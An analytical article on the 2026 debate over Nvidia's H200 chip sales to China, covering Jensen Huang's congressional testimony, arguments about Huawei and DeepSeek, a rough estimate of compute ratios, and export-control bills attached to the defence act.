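Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the case for sales to China in remarks prepared for two House committees in the first week of December 2026. He said that shutting out American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected Chinese market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology for which Huawei became one of the world's largest suppliers. With a guaranteed home market, Huawei could spread the high upfront cost of designing a chip over many orders and then compete with Nvidia abroad on price.

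Huang made the argument more generally in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), writing that the United States does best "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He added that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Nvidia can follow both principles by selling China only older chips in limited numbers, which is roughly what the H200 rule allows.

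Revenue is another argument for allowing the sales. In May 2025 Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion and called it "effectively closed to US industry". Nvidia funds research from its sales, so Chinese orders would help pay for the next generation of chips, which American labs would get first. $50 billion is about 11% of Nvidia's annual revenue at the rate of its latest quarter.

The Trump administration also collects a 25% duty. If Chinese companies had bought every chip that BIS had licensed by May 2026, they would have spent about $24 billion, at the price of $27,000 each given by Reuters' sources, and paid about $6 billion in duty. But the White House does not defend selling every kind of chip. Its spokesperson Matthew Middleton said in December that the most advanced ones must go to American innovators, "not Chinese shell companies" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

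The argument about reliance extends beyond China in DeepSeek's case, because companies in many countries run the models it publishes. A model runs best on the chips its developers tuned it for. If DeepSeek designs its models around Huawei's Ascend chips, a data centre in Brazil that wants to run them cheaply has a reason to buy from Huawei. Keeping DeepSeek on Nvidia hardware could therefore protect Nvidia's sales outside China.

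### The case against selling

McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wanted the December hearings above all to establish how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies had obtained by diversion. He argued that nobody could judge the damage to national security without that number. His argument makes sense if a shortage of chips is what holds Chinese labs back. DeepSeek has good researchers and efficient methods, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem. If it lacks only chips, each H200 would add almost its full value to what the lab can do. A lab that was also short of talent or money would gain less.

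Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," according to EconoTimes. The equipment matters because a country that can't buy chips but can buy the machines to make them will eventually supply itself. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it would benefit commercially from such a ban. But Liang, who wants to buy the chips, agrees that computing power is the main constraint.

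Opponents in Congress come from both parties. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, complained that Chinese developers were speeding up their work by remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met any American who thought "we should let the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us". Both statements are in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). David Feith, a former technology director at the National Security Council, had told the same committee in June that export controls were important for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages (Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*).

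How far sales would narrow the American lead depends on how many chips China can make for itself. A rough way to estimate it is

American advantage = (N − x) ÷ (H + x)

where N is the computing power that Nvidia ships in a year, H is what Huawei makes, and x is what Nvidia sells to China, all measured in H200s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. If each has half the arithmetic speed of an H200, as Huawei promised for the Ascend 950, H is 750,000. Epoch AI also puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Taking the full 4% makes N about 18.75 million.

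| H200s entering China in a year | What the number represents | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | A complete ban | 25 to 1 |
| 50,000 | A generous guess at deliveries by November 2026 | 23 to 1 |
| 200,000 | The ceiling reported in July | 20 to 1 |
| 880,000 | Chips that BIS had licensed by May | 11 to 1 |
| 3.4 million | Chips that companies had asked to sell | 4 to 1 |

The calculation leaves out Google's chips, other Chinese chipmakers, and any hardware that Chinese labs rent or smuggle. It also counts every Nvidia chip outside China as American, which overstates US computing power. Many of Huawei's 2026 chips are probably weaker than the Ascend 950, which would make imported H200s more important than the table suggests.

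Even so, the table shows why opponents objected so strongly to the licences. If China had imported all the licensed chips, it would have gained more than twice as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei alone could provide. The actual deliveries hardly changed the ratio.

The best American lab could have a much smaller lead in chips over the best Chinese lab than the national lead of 11 to 1, which supporters of sales can still call enormous. American companies divide their chips among several competing labs and many customers. But Beijing can direct its smaller supply to the few labs it thinks most likely to catch up, and its rationing in 2026 did favour a handful of leading companies.

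### Whether DeepSeek's efficiency shows that controls fail

A third view, which became popular in January 2025 after DeepSeek released R1, is that controls achieve little because a clever lab can work around a shortage. DeepSeek had trained V3, the basis for R1, cheaply and on chips that Nvidia had weakened for China. The shortage may have helped by pushing the lab's engineers to find more efficient methods, which they will keep using when chips become plentiful. If so, the United States gave up sales and strengthened a competitor.

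V3 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which kept their full arithmetic speed under the first version of the controls. Its success shows that those controls were badly designed, but reveals little about the stricter rules that followed.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang, also disagrees with the third view, since he blames China's lag mainly on a shortage of computing power. The lab's behaviour fits his explanation. It probably pretrained both V4 models on Blackwell chips despite the American controls, which it would have had little reason to do if better methods could replace hardware.

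The effect of the export controls is the difference between how DeepSeek performs now and how it would perform with all the chips it could afford. Nobody can observe the latter, but the eight-month lag that CAISI measured is about what one would expect from a capable lab that is short of chips. The lag also suggests a limit to what the controls can do. They have delayed DeepSeek by months, but they have failed if the goal was to keep Chinese labs from building strong models at all.

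A better version of the argument from efficiency is that efficient labs make the controls harder to enforce. If the outside estimate for V4-Pro is right, DeepSeek needed only a few thousand Blackwell chips to train it. Quantities that small are easy to hide, because officials have to find them among the millions of chips that Nvidia sells.

### What Beijing's refusal did to both arguments

The case for sales depends on Chinese companies buying chips if Washington lets them. In December 2025, reporters asked Huang whether Beijing would allow purchases of the H200. "We don't know. We have no clue," he replied, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Over the following year, Beijing let in a small fraction of the chips that BIS had licensed, while hundreds of thousands waited in Hong Kong. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia said in a quarterly filing that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling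 all the H200s its licences covered. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on the chip for the first half of its financial year.

Beijing provided most of Huawei's protection from competition in 2026, and more American export licences would not have changed that.

Supporters could answer that Beijing's caution proves their point, because it would not ration the H200 unless it expected Chinese labs to become dependent on it. This is a fair inference, and Chinese commentators do worry about Nvidia's software platform, CUDA. But a government that sees the risk can accept only the chips that help it most, as Beijing's July scheme did by reserving Nvidia's chips for training. Running models for hundreds of millions of users takes large numbers of chips year after year, and those orders would build up Huawei. This split serves the United States poorly, because its chips go where they add most to Chinese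 capabilities and Huawei keeps the business that Nvidia wanted to deny it.

Huang told reporters in 2025, "We can't degrade chips that we sell to China, they won't accept that," and Beijing's rejection of the H20 supports his claim. To keep Chinese labs as customers, Nvidia has to offer a chip clearly better than Huawei's best. As Huawei improves, Nvidia would have to offer more powerful chips, which would help the labs more.

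Weaker chips, such as the RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that Chinese internet companies have ordered, may still give Huang part of what he wants. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. If Beijing lets the new cards in, Chinese programmers will keep writing for Nvidia's CUDA software, while their employers gain less training capacity per chip than the H200 would give them. That would serve the goal of keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia better than H200 sales do.

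Events in 2026 weakened the revenue argument the most. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion with hardly any H200 sales to China, so although the company would like the orders, it evidently does not need them to pay for research.

Beijing's refusal also weakens some of the opponents' claims. Warren told the hearing that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China", according to the transcript in the Decoding Fox News newsletter *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026). If she meant the H200, she was probably counting licences as sales, because BIS had approved about 880,000 chips and very few had arrived. She may have been including H20s, most of which Nvidia could sell without a licence until April 2025. An estimate of harm that assumes China will import every licensed chip is too high for 2026, because China chose not to. The estimate could quickly become accurate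 if Beijing changed its mind, since the chips are available and licensed.

### Whether Chinese chips are enough

Huang has also said that China has "all the chips they need" and that Huawei is "flourishing in our absence" and exporting its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. If he is right, refusing to sell Nvidia chips to China does not keep Chinese labs from getting the chips they need.

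He may well be right about the armed forces. An army can run a published model on a few servers, and Beijing would presumably give it priority over companies. But asking prices for H200 servers in mainland China tripled in the year to October 2026, which suggests that AI labs don't have all the chips they need.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Huang's case. If Chinese chips were good enough for every purpose, Chinese labs would have little reason to buy the H200, so allowing its sale would neither bring in revenue nor keep anyone on American technology. Huawei's reported exports also seem inconsistent with a shortage in China, unless the Chinese government values foreign customers enough to make its own labs wait.

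The evidence fits a narrower claim that Chinese chips are good enough for inference but unproven for training a leading model. DeepSeek already divides its work roughly this way, so selling to it would serve Huang's purposes less well than selling to an internet company such as Alibaba. DeepSeek has moved much of its inference software to Ascend, so H200s would mainly add to its training capacity and do little to bring its inference work back to Nvidia.

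The best argument for selling to DeepSeek in particular is that a delivery of H200s early in the year might tempt it to put off the work of moving to Huawei's Ascend chips. The lab reportedly plans to train V5 on them in 2027, which will require solving problems that have held back other Chinese labs. Since DeepSeek publishes many of its tools, those labs could use its solutions. But DeepSeek has watched Washington change its policy on Nvidia's chips several times, and Beijing wants the switch to Huawei to succeed, so the lab would probably continue the work even with H200s, only with less urgency.

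### What Huang told the Senate

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public for about three hours on 3 December 2026, mostly about smuggling, the Singapore company Megaspeed, and his personal relationship with one of its former executives. He said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling, which he had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

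Huang continued to support lawful sales. Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, asked why he supported selling some chips to China when he accepted that Beijing was a threat to national security. He answered that older generations of American technology should be free to compete abroad if the government allowed it. Mollman and Feldman report that Britt called this "totally unacceptable". The H200 is the obvious example of an older generation, though Huang did not mention it or DeepSeek in his written statement.

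Some of Huang's other answers made licensed sales harder to defend, because a licence is only useful if someone knows who ends up using the chips. When Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to users linked to the Chinese military, Huang said that those users were not his customers and that identifying them was "a real problem for the world, for us". Two days earlier, according to the Republican majority's account in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he had told House investigators that he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia chips and that he deferred to the government on such questions. Yet the PLA had sought Nvidia chips in a purchasing notice the year before. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* points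 out that Huang had once said he was certain China was not using American chips to train its weapons.

McGuire concluded that the government should not leave enforcing export controls to private companies. He also pointed to a gap in the rules, which do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. Nvidia's answer is Fleet Intelligence, software that helps verify a chip's location. Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States to use it, but Huang conceded that some customers and countries might refuse. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

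### The bills in the defence act

On 9 December 2026, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the National Defense Authorization Act included three export-control bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The act sets policy for the Pentagon. Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century, so members attach other bills that might not pass alone.

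Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing soon denounced the plan to add all three chip bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and he gave it shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang.

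| Bill | Main provisions | Effect on an H200 sale to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, addresses remote use of chips abroad, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | BIS could still approve it, but Congress would have a chance to stop it |
| Chip Security Act | Tells the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad | Someone would have to track or monitor DeepSeek's chips |
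| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of ASML and Tokyo Electron, and gives allied countries 150 days to adopt matching rules | No direct effect, but Huawei would find it harder to make a substitute |

In November, three Republican committee chairmen in the House had also called for the Remote Access Security Act (Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026)), a fourth measure beyond the three that The Business Times lists. The AI Overwatch Act now partly overlaps with it, as it includes language backed by Senator Dave McCormick on Chinese firms that use chips in foreign data centres.

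The three bills would write into law the Trump administration's existing distinction between Blackwell and older chips, and neither this president nor the next could change it for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that Warren summed the bills up as "Don't send chips to China," but their limits on chip sales are narrower than that, and none of them bans the H200. Nvidia could still sell older chips to China, as Huang wants, if BIS and Congress agreed to each sale.

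A sale to DeepSeek would be the most likely to draw objections during the 30-day window. BIS normally keeps its licensing records confidential, but a review by Congress would alert the members who accuse DeepSeek of helping the Chinese military. If Congress can block a licence only by passing a joint resolution, as with arms sales, the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A determined administration could therefore still complete the sale, but Nvidia might decide that one order did not justify the political conflict.

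Location tracking could cause problems for both Washington and Beijing. Nvidia's general counsel has testified that the company's tracking system is not well suited to chips of the H200's generation, so the Commerce Department might have to accept inventory checks, which would require inspectors or auditors in a Chinese data centre. Beijing already says that American chips could be a cybersecurity risk, and a legal requirement to report their location to a foreign government would give it another reason to keep them out.

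The MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking machines matter most after 2027. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened that part to require American permission instead. ASML still gets about a fifth of its revenue from China. If the controls keep Huawei's output low, the chip shortage will last longer and DeepSeek will want H200s more.

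Nvidia opposed this kind of legislation until recently. In 2025 it led a lobbying campaign, supported by the White House, that got an earlier measure, the GAIN AI Act, dropped from the defence bill. Banks told Huang at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. Nvidia loses little by accepting the new bills, since it already expects no data-centre revenue from China.

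The ban on Blackwell would, however, limit how long Huang's strategy could work. If the act takes effect around the end of 2026, the H200 will be close to the best Nvidia chip that a Chinese lab can lawfully buy until at least the middle of 2028. If Huawei's Ascend 960DT arrives in early 2027 as planned, and in quantity, Nvidia will have nothing clearly better that it can lawfully offer and will have to rely on its software and prices to keep customers such as DeepSeek.
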